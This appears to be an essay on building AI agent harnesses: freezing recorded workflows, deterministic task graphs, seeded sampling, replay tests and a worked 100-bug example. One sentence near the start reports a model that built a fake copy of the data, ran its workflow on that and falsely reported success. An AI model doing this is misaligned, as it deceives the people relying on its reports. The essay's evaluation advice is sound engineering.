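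The workflows built from one recording failed because a single example doesn't show which details can change. If the only recording shows a user moving a wake-up alarm earlier, "wake-up" and "earlier" may become fixed parts of the workflow. Three recordings were enough for all three requests. LOOP always uses one recording, which is reasonable only if nothing changes between runs except the time and the tool results.

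In an earlier version of the system, the model also built its own copy of the artists it had seen in the recordings, ran the workflow on that copy and falsely reported success. García-Carrasco and colleagues then added a rule that every value must come from the real system.

Ten cases per request are too few to show that the workflows are more reliable than the agent. The new cases also reused the instructions from the recorded cases, with different users and data, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone phrases a request differently.

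### Moving the control flow into code

Freezing a whole run removes the model's judgement along with its variation. A milder option is to let code control the order of the steps while the model writes the content. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and stopping belong in code, because a model that samples each of these decisions will sometimes get one wrong, and a long run contains many of them. This is a good argument when the steps are known in advance, but they aren't when an agent is looking for an unfamiliar bug.

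*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) represents a piece of work as a graph. Each node produces one document from inputs that the developer has declared, and code decides which nodes to run. A node's ID is a hash of its instructions, its inputs and the IDs of the nodes it depends on. If the ID hasn't changed, the system reuses the saved document. Otherwise, it reruns the node and everything that depends on it.

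They tested this on a memo about expanding a health system's online appointments, running each test three times. The first test changed a document about recruiting staff, which was irrelevant to the memo. The graph left the memo unchanged in all three runs. Two versions of an ordinary agent rewrote the memo in every run. One added recruitment material in two of its three runs, and the other added it in all three.

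The second test added a budget condition to the criteria behind the memo. All three systems put the condition in the memo, but only the graph kept the supporting documents consistent with it. The graph took 74 seconds, while the ordinary agents took 39 and 31.

The first result follows almost directly from the design, because the graph recorded that the memo didn't depend on recruitment and the ordinary agents didn't have that information. If a developer forgot to declare a real dependency, the graph would leave the memo unchanged even when it needed updating. Rosen and Rosen also acknowledge that an ordinary agent loop may still suit open-ended exploration, so it makes sense to start with a loop and move steps into a graph once they keep recurring.

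### What freezing loses when the task changes

A frozen method can't respond to anything that wasn't in its recordings. Suppose the weather service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. An agent might notice that 77 degrees is implausible for Beijing in December, but LOOP would write it to the file without raising an error, because it doesn't check outputs. A clumsy first method also stays in use indefinitely, even after a better model becomes available.

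Checks on the output, such as a plausible range and the expected unit, catch some of these problems. When a check fails, the harness should give the task back to the agent. PreAct, a system described by García-Carrasco and colleagues, does this whenever the screen doesn't match the expected state in its program. It also helps to send a small share of tasks to the live agent anyway and compare the results, since a check can catch only the changes its author anticipated.

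### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose a team wants to fix 100 bugs, each with its own test suite, and serves its own model with SGLang. Each attempt takes 30 three-second model calls.

**Exploration.** The harness makes eight attempts per bug, each in a fresh container and with seeds from the formula above. This takes 100 × 8 × 30 = 24,000 model calls, or 20 hours of model time spread over parallel attempts. Deterministic mode stays off so that the attempts run at full speed. According to SGLang's documentation, a seed in a request works without that mode, so the attempts still use different, logged draws. Rounding can still change a token if someone reruns an attempt.

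Suppose the tests accept at least one attempt on 60 of the bugs. For each of these bugs, the harness selects the accepted attempt with the lowest attempt number. Selecting the first accepted attempt to finish would make the choice depend on network speed.

If the attempts used production settings, the team can also compute pass@1 and pass^8 from the same 800 results, with no further calls. The 60% is pass@8, so the team shouldn't report it as the success rate of a single attempt.

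**Replay.** The team adds the 60 winning runs to continuous integration, the service that runs tests after every code change. Each replay takes the model's outputs from the log and runs the tools live in the original container, and the bug's tests must pass at the end. Replay makes no model calls, while running the same 60 tasks live would take 1,800 calls per code change, or 36,000 a day at 20 changes a day. The suite should also include some failed runs, because winning runs may never reach the code that handles errors.

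As a live check, the harness makes one new attempt at each of the 100 bugs every night, using a new master seed. The 100 attempts take 3,000 calls in total. Changed prompts also need live attempts because the log contains no responses to them.

Deterministic serving is necessary only for runs that someone will have to regenerate. Suppose an auditor wants to regenerate the runs for five security fixes. Eight attempts at each fix take 1,200 calls in total, or an hour of model time, and the 34% average slowdown that LMSYS measured adds about 20 minutes. Using deterministic mode for all 100 bugs would add almost seven hours. The team has to choose the five in advance and run them on a separate server with the mode on, because switching it on later can't recover the rounding of an earlier run. For training, Hu and colleagues similarly recommend full determinism only for debugging, regression tests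 and research.

### Signs of a badly built mixture

**The replays pass while live success falls.** Suppose all 60 replays pass every day, but the weekly average success rate of the nightly live runs drops from 35% to 25%. The replays reuse recorded outputs, so they can't detect a worse model, a changed service or a new kind of bug. A team that releases new versions whenever the replays pass would miss the drop.

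If every bug gets either eight passes or none, the eight attempts may be identical because they share a seed, such as the default in SGLang's deterministic mode. According to vLLM's documentation, its server-wide seed defaults to 0, so restarting the server and sending the same requests can repeat the previous day's results, which can then be mistaken for independent confirmation. Counting the distinct outputs among the eight attempts reveals whether they are identical, and comparing outputs between days reveals whether the results were repeated.

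**The score improves only on the tuned seed.** Suppose a team tests ten equally good prompts on one master seed and keeps the best. Luck alone will make the winner look better than average. The team should compare the winner with the old prompt on master seeds it didn't use for tuning. If the gain disappears, the prompt only suited the draws from the tuning seed.

If costs rise although most tasks use frozen workflows, the workflows may be failing their checks more often, which sends more tasks back to the agent. Users still get answers, so this is easy to miss unless the harness logs every fallback and someone watches the rate.
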